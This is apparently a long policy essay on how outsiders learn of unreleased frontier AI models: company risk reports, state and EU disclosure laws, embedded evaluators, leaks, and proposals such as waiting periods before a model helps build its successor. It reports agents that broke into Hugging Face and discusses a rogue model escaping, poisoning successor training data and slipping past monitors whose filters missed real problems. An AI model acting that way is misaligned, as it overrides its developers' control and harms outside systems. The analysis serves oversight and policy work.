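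Defenders also need to judge which AI systems are safe to rely on. Axios reported that Anthropic used its unreleased Model 2 heavily for tasks including generating data. If some of that data goes into training later public models, they may share Model 2's flaws, so a defender who wants protection against Model 2 has reason to be wary of them. Outsiders could not have known to ask about this before August.

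One lab's disclosure can lead another to discover its own problems. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach prompted the review in which Anthropic found three incidents of its own. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest had gone undetected for about three months.

### Company risk reports

The public learned about Model 2 from a risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing such a report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The August report's coverage date was 15 July, the earliest date allowed. Model 2 was already Anthropic's most capable model by then, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), so at least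 30 days passed before the public learned about it.

Anthropic's reports cover every public model, but they have to cover an internal model only if the company decides that its risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. The relevant risks are misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. At a minimum, the reports must include any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic identifies a significantly riskier internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes that judgement, which may be some time after staff begin using the model.

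Hacking ability does not trigger a report on its own, and thezvi finds it odd that the August report leaves cyber risks out of its main threats. Hacking is the ability that matters most for the hospital in the example. A large improvement in hacking would probably also increase the risk from misalignment, because a model could use the same skills to escape, so Anthropic might report it anyway.

The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It gives several of Model 2's scores but doesn't explain how Anthropic built the model. It also describes how the company monitors its models, which helps outsiders judge whether a lab would catch a rogue system before outsiders had to face it. In thezvi's account, automated monitors check samples of internal traffic and filter out likely false alarms, and researchers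 then review around 50 of the remaining cases a week. In two of Anthropic's tests of this process, the filter also removed most of the real problems. thezvi was at first sceptical of the reports but now values them, on the assumption that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

Even a candid company can't report problems it hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Readers found out in August 2026, 15 months after it began.

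Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the redactions stop readers from judging the report's conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when thezvi wrote about that report.

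METR has reviewed parts of the reports anyway, and its work shows why an outside reader with private information is useful. The February report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models did too well on most of the relevant tests for the results to be informative. METR had also seen unpublished material, and it judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

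### Confidential reports to governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that these summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule" and informs the office in writing. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

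Outside defenders can read almost none of this. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk are both exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in January 2027. It may, but does not have to, pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government, so a warning could reach people who run public defences.

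An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted false statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm.

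Quarterly summaries can give the state little notice before a model's public release. If staff start using a model the day after their company sends a summary, the state may not hear about it for three months. If the public release comes 15 weeks after internal use begins, officials would learn of the model about two weeks before the public could use it.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's, but Kwon and Casper describe several differences. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and they must register with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there. Unlike SB 53, the act does not protect whistleblowers, and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

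The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to inspect these models and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

It is less clear whether the act covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Under the act, a company can put an AI system into service "for own use". A recital (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the law) adds that a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Staff usually use a model through software that connects it to company data and tools, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most models in internal use, though they describe key boundaries of the act as untested.

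European regulators may still learn little about internal models. Under the code of practice that accompanies the act, a developer writes a detailed report on a model's abilities when it puts the model on the market. For an internal model, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes, along with reports of any serious incidents. This is hard to reconcile with the recital, because if internal use puts a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too.

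### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws and find the same gaps in a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025.

California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A model that writes most of a lab's code surely qualifies, but one that six researchers use to design training runs might not, even though it could do as much damage to the next model.

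Another gap is that the rules require checks at fixed moments, while internal models change continually. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company considered each change too small to matter, it has nothing to disclose before its next quarterly summary. The EU's code does require an update when a model's abilities change materially, but it lets developers decide what is material.

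Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist. Users, researchers and journalists produce information about public models that the developer doesn't control, but they don't do this for internal ones. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. California's officials receive summaries without the underlying test results and have no independent way to check those summaries.

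This lack of information is the gap that most directly allows a hidden lead. A clear definition of "extensive" use would not reveal a model that a company had failed to mention. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to hand over the data behind their summaries and to keep records that inspectors can check. They compare this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. They also suggest basing legal duties on how much computing power a company uses to run a model. Inspectors could verify that amount more easily than a company's description of what the model does, but it might be a poor guide to the danger.

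Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focus on making better use of the existing rules. They propose a single kind of report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A company would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. The report could generally cover only the company's most capable or most dangerous internal model. Information about how employees might misuse the model would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

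The IAPS proposal would close part of the second gap, because a new model, rather than a fixed date, would trigger the report. Anthropic's risk analysis of Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, the day the company announced the model. Under the proposal, regulators could have had a report around 24 February, six weeks earlier.

An earlier report would also be less accurate. thezvi notes that Anthropic's reviews before internal use are much shorter than its later ones and draw most of their evidence from older snapshots of the model. The most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only after staff started using it. A company would therefore have to update its first report as it learned more. Otherwise, regulators would be relying on the company's least informed judgement.

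### Evaluators inside the labs

An outsider who works inside a lab can check what the company reports. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

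These evaluators can learn about models the company has not announced, and they don't have to take its summaries on trust. But the public gets their conclusions late and without much of the evidence, as with METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing.

AI evaluators need the lab's agreement, unlike bank examiners, who work for a government and can enter without the bank's consent. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers should not be organisations whose success depends entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. METR, which needs good relations with the labs, may still be reluctant to publish damaging findings. OpenAI uses several evaluators, which reduces the effect of any one group's reluctance, but it agrees the scope of the evaluations with all of them.

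### Leaks and staff accounts

The public first learned of Mythos by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left descriptions of the model in a publicly searchable data store. In a draft blog post, Anthropic wrote that it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The company then confirmed that the model was "a step change" in performance and said that "early access customers" were already trying it. A few outside companies therefore had access before Anthropic announced its partners in April.

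The leak gave everyone else 12 days of extra warning, but defenders can't rely on leaks. Staff accounts are more deliberate, such as the anonymous interviews Axios used for its November report on unreleased models. That report reached everyone at once but gave defenders no measurements to plan with.

California protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although contractors may see problems that employees miss.

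| Channel | What it covers | When it arrives | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Public models and the riskiest internal ones | Every 3 to 6 months, or within 30 days of finding a much riskier internal model | Everyone, with redactions |
| California, SB 53 | Risks from internal use; critical incidents | Every 3 months by default; incidents within 15 days | State officials; the public gets yearly incident summaries from 2027 |
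| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Risks from internal use; critical incidents | Every 3 months; incidents within 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act and code | Safety processes and serious incidents; detailed reports on marketed models | Depends on market release, material changes and incidents | EU regulators |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever their agreements with the lab allow | After weeks or months of work | Everyone, with redactions |
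| Leaks and staff accounts | Whatever insiders or accidents reveal | Unpredictable | Everyone |

Ordinary defenders can read only what labs publish voluntarily, what evaluators publish with the labs' cooperation, and what leaks. The reports on internal use that the laws require go to officials. A lab could therefore obey all of those laws and still hide its lead from the public, as long as nobody leaked it.

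### Reasons for secrecy

Fuller disclosure could make theft more likely, because thieves learn where to look if a company announces a powerful model before its security is ready. Kwon and Casper expect unreleased models to be prime targets for foreign governments, because they may be more capable than any model on sale. The best protection includes keeping the model on computers with no internet connection. This is expensive and slows down work, so a company racing its competitors may put it off.

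This objection is stronger against detailed disclosure than against admitting that a model exists. A capable intelligence agency probably assumes that every frontier lab has something better than its public models. It would gain far more from knowing where a lab stores a model's parameters or which employees can access them. Reports to regulators could contain these details, and they create another place to steal them from. The Mythos leak came from an unsecured data store and did not require a sophisticated attack.

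Rivals could also learn from what a lab discloses. Details of its training methods might let them catch up without doing the research themselves, and the lab would then have less reason to pay for the next advance. Faster rivals would strengthen the hope that many AI systems can hold a rogue one in check, since more companies would be near the frontier, but they might also leave every lab less time for safety work.

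Even just announcing that a model exists could intensify the race between labs. OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra when Anthropic disclosed Model 2. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic kept going while others slowed, it would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A competitor that believed this would have a reason to stop being careful.

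Secrecy can also keep companies racing. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has a model that can automate its research, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It can hardly get such evidence if its competitors hide their best models. A company that doesn't know how far ahead it is may keep developing at full speed even when its closest rival is months behind.

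### Sharing scores but not methods

Most of the harm from disclosure comes from explaining how a lab built or protects a model, while defenders mainly need to know what the model can do. This makes partial disclosure attractive. For Model 2, Anthropic published test scores, a comparison with Mythos 5 and an account of what staff used the model for, but left out technical details that would help anyone copy it. The company also says where it has redacted a report and aims to give a brief reason.

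*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends "targeted transparency". Before using a highly advanced model internally, a lab would write a system card on its abilities, tests and safeguards, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. An agency could then warn hospitals and power companies in time to prepare for a certain kind of attack, without naming the lab. But those organisations would not know which company to call during an attack, or which public models might share the new model's flaws.

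If Anthropic had published only Model 2's score on a general index, outsiders would have underestimated its lead in research ability. A defender would learn more from results on specific tasks, such as how many known browser flaws a model can turn into working attacks. But even these tests eventually stop registering improvements, as Anthropic's most concrete ones had by August. After that, outsiders may be unable to tell how far ahead a lab is, even if it publishes every score.

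## Proposals to change when models are released or used internally

A warning about an unreleased model may give a hospital time to prepare, but the hospital still can't run a model as capable. That gap narrows only if labs release their models sooner or start using them later. Four proposals from 2026 would change one or both of those dates.

### Delay both or neither

*Beware delaying public deployment* recommends that a lab not delay a model's public release unless it also slows development and internal use. The post appeared in June, when Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview but the public had no access to it. It first argues that a model used internally shapes its successors. If the decisive mistake happens when a model automates research inside the lab, delaying public release does not prevent it, and outsiders fall further behind in the meantime.

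The post also lists benefits that the public loses when a release is delayed. Release gives many people access to frontier abilities, which makes it harder for one company to gain extreme power. It also gives outside safety researchers better models to study and use, and lets everyone see what AI can do. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress take off, while the public uses models that are months old. The post gives this as one reason why nobody in the scenario acts effectively.

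The post considers the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos-level models quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. The obvious objection is misuse, and the risk of hacking makes this conclusion hard to accept. Even by late May, maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A release in February would have given criminals a very good tool for building exploits before any of those patches existed. The damage might have been terrible for the hospitals and banks affected, even if it fell far short of a global catastrophe.

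For stronger models, the post acknowledges that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It argues that the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, because public use reveals what a model can do and lets more people defend themselves. Beyond that, it argues, delays would probably do harm, because the worst weapons may come from technologies that superintelligent systems invent later, and a society that had followed AI's progress closely would be better prepared for them.

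Another drawback, plausibly the biggest according to the post, is that rivals can use a released model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers. This speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's lead. A lab could make its public models refuse to help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do, but the post claims only that this would reduce the effect.

A lab could follow the recommendation by releasing models sooner or by delaying their internal use, with very different consequences. One reader commented that the recommendation really implied delaying development and internal use. According to a footnote that goes further than the main text, the best policy for models that can almost or fully automate AI research would be to release them publicly before using them for that research.

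### A wait before building the successor

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would require a lab that has trained a new frontier model to wait before using it to develop a more capable one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before it helps to make the next.

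Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait that long before using the model for research on upcoming models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety research is exempt. Amodei expects the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

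A two-week wait may be too short to learn how a model behaves. At OpenAI, seven or eight weeks passed between the first sighting of an agent on a message board and the discovery that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A 14-day wait starting at the first sighting would have ended well before that discovery, and a 60-day wait would have ended shortly after it.

Most of the criticism concerns competition. Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the American frontier labs, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. A ninety-day wait is a quarter to a half of that lead. A law covering every American lab might barely change their order, but it would slow them and not Chinese labs, and the wait would recur with each new model. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States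 has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills that would do so.

How much a lab loses by keeping its newest model out of research for three months depends on how much the model helps with that research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects several sceptical arguments on this point. Naam argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each improvement in AI should speed up the next by less. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, a lab loses little by waiting. If METR is right that AI already accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, a lab loses a lot, but the feedback loop that the wait guards against is also real.

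Other critics think Amodei's proposal targets the wrong thing. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar argues that slowing down is insufficient and calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which Dean Ball wrote before Amodei's essay, raises nearly the opposite concern. Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep humans in control of AI development. He worries that fear of runaway self-improvement will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, something researchers have done for years. A temporary wait would be fairly mild compared with such rules, since researchers could keep using their older models during it.

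The waiting period poses a different problem for outside defenders because it leaves the release date to the lab. A company could wait the full 90 days, build the successor and never let the public use either model.

### Ninety days in public

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports the waiting period but wants to amend it. His rule, published on 2 December, would bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. He expects this to help researchers find and fix alignment problems, to alert the public and governments, to keep power from concentrating in the leading company, and to make labs race less.

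The rule would not force a lab to release anything on a particular day. Patel wants labs to take the time to make a model honest and to build safeguards against its use for bioweapons and cyberattacks. Public versions could also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use them to get ahead during the 90 days. In his example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only after Fable, the version with more safeguards, had been available to the public.

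Patel thinks the gap will otherwise grow even if release lags stay the same, because AI will progress more each month. He also expects the lags to lengthen. To release a model, a lab must build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and train the model in skills such as making slides, none of which helps it build the next model. New models may also become unpopular as they start to replace office workers, and a lab could avoid that anger by improving its AI in private. The revenue from today's models will also seem small compared with the rewards of reaching superintelligence first.

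Employees told Mills in November that some models may be too dangerous to release to the public. Patel answers that such a model is even less fit to build its successor. He argues that if the lab's monitors can't catch it helping a stranger make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build the next one.

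This argument is convincing for a model that its own developers can't control, which is how Mills's sources describe some unreleased models. It is weaker for a model that does whatever its user asks. Such a model could be disastrous if released to millions of strangers, a few of whom will try thousands of prompts to get past its filters, but fairly safe if used only by a few hundred vetted researchers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for this kind of reason, fearing other people's use of its hacking skills more than the model's own misbehaviour. Filters that determined strangers can get past may therefore make a model unsafe to release without making it unsafe to use internally.

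Staff also learn a lot about a model by using it, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and a lab that released a model before using it internally might leave its customers to discover the most worrying behaviour. Patel's rule restricts only work on the successor, so staff could still spend the 90 days, and the weeks before them, testing the model and using it for other jobs. *Beware delaying public deployment* also says that internal use helps a lab judge a model's alignment, but favours trying the model first in settings with lower stakes than AI research.

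### Keeping the strongest models inside

According to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating the opposite course in November, which was to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. The companies would still earn money from the models by selling products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company might then buy a list of promising molecules, or a bank a set of software fixes, without being able to question the model itself.

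Denying customers access to a model would deal with their misuse of it more thoroughly than any filter. People who can't talk to a model can't trick it into explaining how to make a pathogen, and competitors can't train on answers they never see. Some products would also be easy to check. A bank's engineers can read and test a proposed repair, whether a person or a model wrote it, although a skilful saboteur might hide a flaw they would miss.

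Anthropic replied to Mills that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. An internal-only policy leaves the model on the lab's computers, where it can write code for its successors with nobody outside watching. Outsiders would never get the lab's newest models, and the gap between those models and the ones available outside would grow with each new one. Defenders would depend for their best tools on the company most likely to be hosting the rogue system. They could not use a rival's equivalent instead, because rivals would be withholding theirs too.

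The plan also requires better security than the labs have shown so far. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, when only selected partners were supposed to have access. Some insiders who spoke to Mills would stop training new models altogether rather than keep them internal, which would at least prevent new models from being stolen or escaping.

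### The day the successor is ready

To compare the proposals, suppose a lab finishes a new model on day 0, when the public has an older one. The lab needs 105 days (fifteen weeks) to prepare the new model for release, the same as for Mythos-class models. Building a successor with the new model's help takes 60 days. That is a guess, but Anthropic finished Models 2, 3 and 4 about one or two months apart.

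Let S be the day on which the new model starts work on the successor, B the number of days the work takes and L the day of public release. When the successor is ready, defenders have had the new model for

H = S + B − L

days. If H is negative, they are still waiting for it.

| Rule | New model starts helping | Successor ready | What defenders can use that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait, the usual practice | day 0 | day 60 | the old model; the new one is 45 days away |
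| Anthropic's 14-day wait | day 14 | day 74 | the old model; the new one is 31 days away |
| Amodei's wait, 60 days | day 60 | day 120 | the new model, for the past 15 days |
| Amodei's wait, 90 days | day 90 | day 150 | the new model, for the past 45 days |
| Public and internal use start together | day 105 | day 165 | the new model, for the past 60 days |
| Patel's 90 days in public | day 195 | day 255 | the new model, for the past 150 days |
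| Internal only | day 0 | day 60 | the old model, and products made with the new one |

Defenders are always at least one model behind on that day because the successor is brand new. They are two behind under the usual practice or an internal-only policy.

Amodei's wait helps defenders here only because the lab releases the new model on day 105. If the lab took 200 days to release it, defenders would still have the old model when the successor was ready, even with a 90-day wait. Under Patel's rule, S is always L + 90, so H is 90 + B however long the lab takes to release the model. Patel's rule would also help defenders more than Amodei's wait if AI made research much faster. If the successor took 20 days to build, defenders would have had the new model for 110 days by the time the successor was ready under Patel's rule, and for five days under Amodei's 90-day wait.

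Patel's 150 days would even be long enough for some open-weight models to catch up. With Epoch AI's average lag of four months, an open-weight model with roughly the same general ability as the new model would appear about a month before its successor. Defenders who wanted a system from another developer could then run that one on their own machines. On Epoch AI's stricter measure, the lag is six months, so the open-weight model would appear about a month after the successor.

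A lab could avoid most of these delays by building the successor without the new model. METR's estimates imply that Anthropic's research is about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. Work that takes 60 days with AI would then take about 102 days without it, and less with the older model. Under Patel's rule, the lab could have a successor by day 102, before the new model had reached the public, and defenders would again be two models behind.

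The rule would still have helped, since a misaligned new model would have had no part in making the successor. This also weakens the objection about competition, because a 90-day wait would delay the lab by six weeks at most. But if the newest model made research five times as fast as older ones could, the same work would take 300 days without it, and the lab would do better to release the model and wait. Patel's rule would therefore give labs the most reason to release early when the feedback loop was strongest. Until the loop was strong enough to do this, protecting the defenders' head start would require a rule about when a lab may train the successor at all, whichever models it uses.

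| Proposal | Release lag | Capability gap | Misuse by people | Speed of AI research | Rivals' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay both or neither | near zero | smaller | more at first, unclear later | faster at rivals; slower at the lab if it delays internal use | easier to catch up, less to fear from a hidden lead |
| Amodei's wait | unchanged | grows more slowly | little direct effect | slower at labs under the rule | labs outside the rule gain ground |
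| Patel's 90 days | the public goes first for research on successors | smallest if labs can't do without the new model | more than with an internal-only policy; depends on safeguards | slowest, with the same condition | reason to release early; labs outside the rule gain ground |
| Internal only | no end | largest | least from customers; theft and staff misuse remain | no slower at the lab; rivals can't copy | reason to race against leads they can't see |

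### Human attackers and rogue systems

The proposals conflict because delaying a model's release helps defend against human attackers outside the lab but makes it harder to defend against a rogue AI that starts inside it. Human attackers mostly use publicly available models. While a lab holds back a stronger one, they go without it, and the lab can use it to find and report security flaws or lend it to selected defenders. A rogue AI inside the lab already has the stronger model, so a longer delay gives it more time against opponents with weaker ones.

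*Beware delaying public deployment* considers a strategy that makes full use of the lag against human attackers. Labs would always keep public models behind the frontier, so that defenders with special access stayed far ahead of criminals. The post warns that this would take great discipline and lose the labs a great deal of revenue, and that if a much better model did reach the public, society would be unprepared for the large jump. The strategy also depends on the restricted models staying loyal. If one of them went rogue, most of its opponents would be poorly equipped to resist it, because they, like the criminals, would have had only the weaker public models.

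Delaying a model's release protects against criminals only until they can get the same ability elsewhere. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on one test of browser exploits, and it came out about six months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Keeping Mythos Preview private beyond that point would have done little to stop that kind of attack. The danger from models used inside the lab continues, because by then the staff have moved on to a more capable one.

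Suppose that each month of delay prevents 10 units of harm from human attackers, until an open-weight model catches up after six months, and that the delay adds 2 units of expected harm from a rogue system in the first month, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and so on, as the lab gets further ahead. Each of the first four months then prevents more harm than it adds, the fifth breaks even, and every later month adds more than it prevents. Nobody knows the real numbers, and someone who thinks a rogue system is very unlikely would choose a longer delay. But if the benefit runs out while the added risk keeps rising, a limited delay is easier to defend than a permanent one.

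The conflict is milder in biology than in hacking. *Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that attackers will have a greater natural advantage in biology, but argues that refusals work better there because a model can turn down dangerous requests without hurting defenders much. A lab could release a model with strict biology filters and lose little. In hacking, strict filters also stop defenders, as Hugging Face found when safeguards blocked its investigation.

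In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This protects against criminals but lengthens the lag between internal use and release. It also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Those two steps also delay its own staff's access to new models, so they fit the advice to delay both internal use and release, or neither. Whether outsiders end up with models closer to Anthropic's best depends on which delay lasts longer, and the company has set no end date for the pause on releases.

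### What counts as use

A waiting period needs a definition of the work it forbids. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research "aimed at" developing future models, so whether a task is allowed depends on its purpose. During the wait, an engineer might ask the new model to repair a data centre's scheduling software. That is maintenance, but it will also speed up the next training run. Safety research is exempt, but a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it a better product and research assistant.

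Labs could also get the new model's help indirectly, by having it write training examples for a small model that then does the research. A strict rule would have to cover anything trained on the new model's output, and in a company where AI writes most of the code, it would be hard to tell what fell outside the rule.

It is also hard to define when a waiting period starts. Labs save many snapshots of a model during training and keep training it after staff have started using it. A company could start counting from an early snapshot, or call a new model a minor update that doesn't advance the frontier. OpenAI planned to train the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra further for later versions, and it is not obvious whether each version would need its own waiting period.

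Patel's rule also needs a definition of public release. He would accept Fable as the public version of Mythos, although Fable 5 passed users with hacking questions to an older model. A lab could restrict the public version much more, by making it refuse most difficult requests or pricing it so high that hardly anyone used it. Ninety days of such a release would teach outsiders little and would not help defenders. The rule would have to set a minimum for what the public version can do and how many people can use it.

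Checking compliance is easier than writing the definitions. A lab's logs can record which models its researchers called and from which computers, and evaluators working inside the company could inspect them. But thezvi doubts that risk assessments, testing and audits would do much to constrain a company that wanted to evade them. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy, which thezvi takes as a sign that even a willing company may prepare one submission for the law and a different one "for real". La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei would give regulators the power to block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain thresholds without matching safeguards. That would be a stronger sanction than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

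### Covering every lab

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic. A company that follows such a rule gives its competitors two weeks with each model and gets nothing in return unless they copy it. Amodei hopes they will, as part of what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices help it recruit and so put pressure on the others.

Competition law also restricts agreements between rival labs to slow down, including agreements on a common wait. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* mentions limited exemptions from antitrust law as one possible form of that support.

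The existing agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is weak. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump described it as "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, though the Democrats who won the November midterms may pursue them.

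An American law would also need some way to deal with foreign labs. Amodei has proposed talks with China, but warns that an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement. A limit on using models for research is especially easy to break in secret, since outsiders can't see how a lab uses a model internally. Because releases are public, inspectors abroad could confirm that a Chinese lab had released a model 90 days ago, but they couldn't confirm that its researchers hadn't used a stronger one.

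### A common limit on training

Jakub Pachocki's proposal would stop a lab before it builds a stronger model. In the post in which OpenAI published its pretraining record, he calls on developers to commit not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One example he gives is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, the measure behind OpenAI's loss figures. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models by the time anyone first uses them, which would cover internal use.

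This kind of limit could shrink an internal lead without any rule about release dates. If every lab stops at the same limit for longer than the release lag, publicly available models become as capable as the labs' internal ones. Outside defenders and open-weight developers could catch up while the labs worked on monitoring.

The gap would probably not close completely. Perplexity doesn't measure what a lab does after pretraining, so a lab could stay at the limit for a year and still make its internal models much better through reinforcement learning. Pachocki also admits that labs' scores are hard to compare because they use different data, and thezvi adds that labs split text into pieces in different ways. A lab that wanted to appear to be below a limit might choose a test that its model did badly on.

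Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. The model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not propose a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has been named to verify the milestone, and that Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company would have to accept the same measurements. If he is right that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, the labs may have only months to agree before one of them passes the level that worries him.
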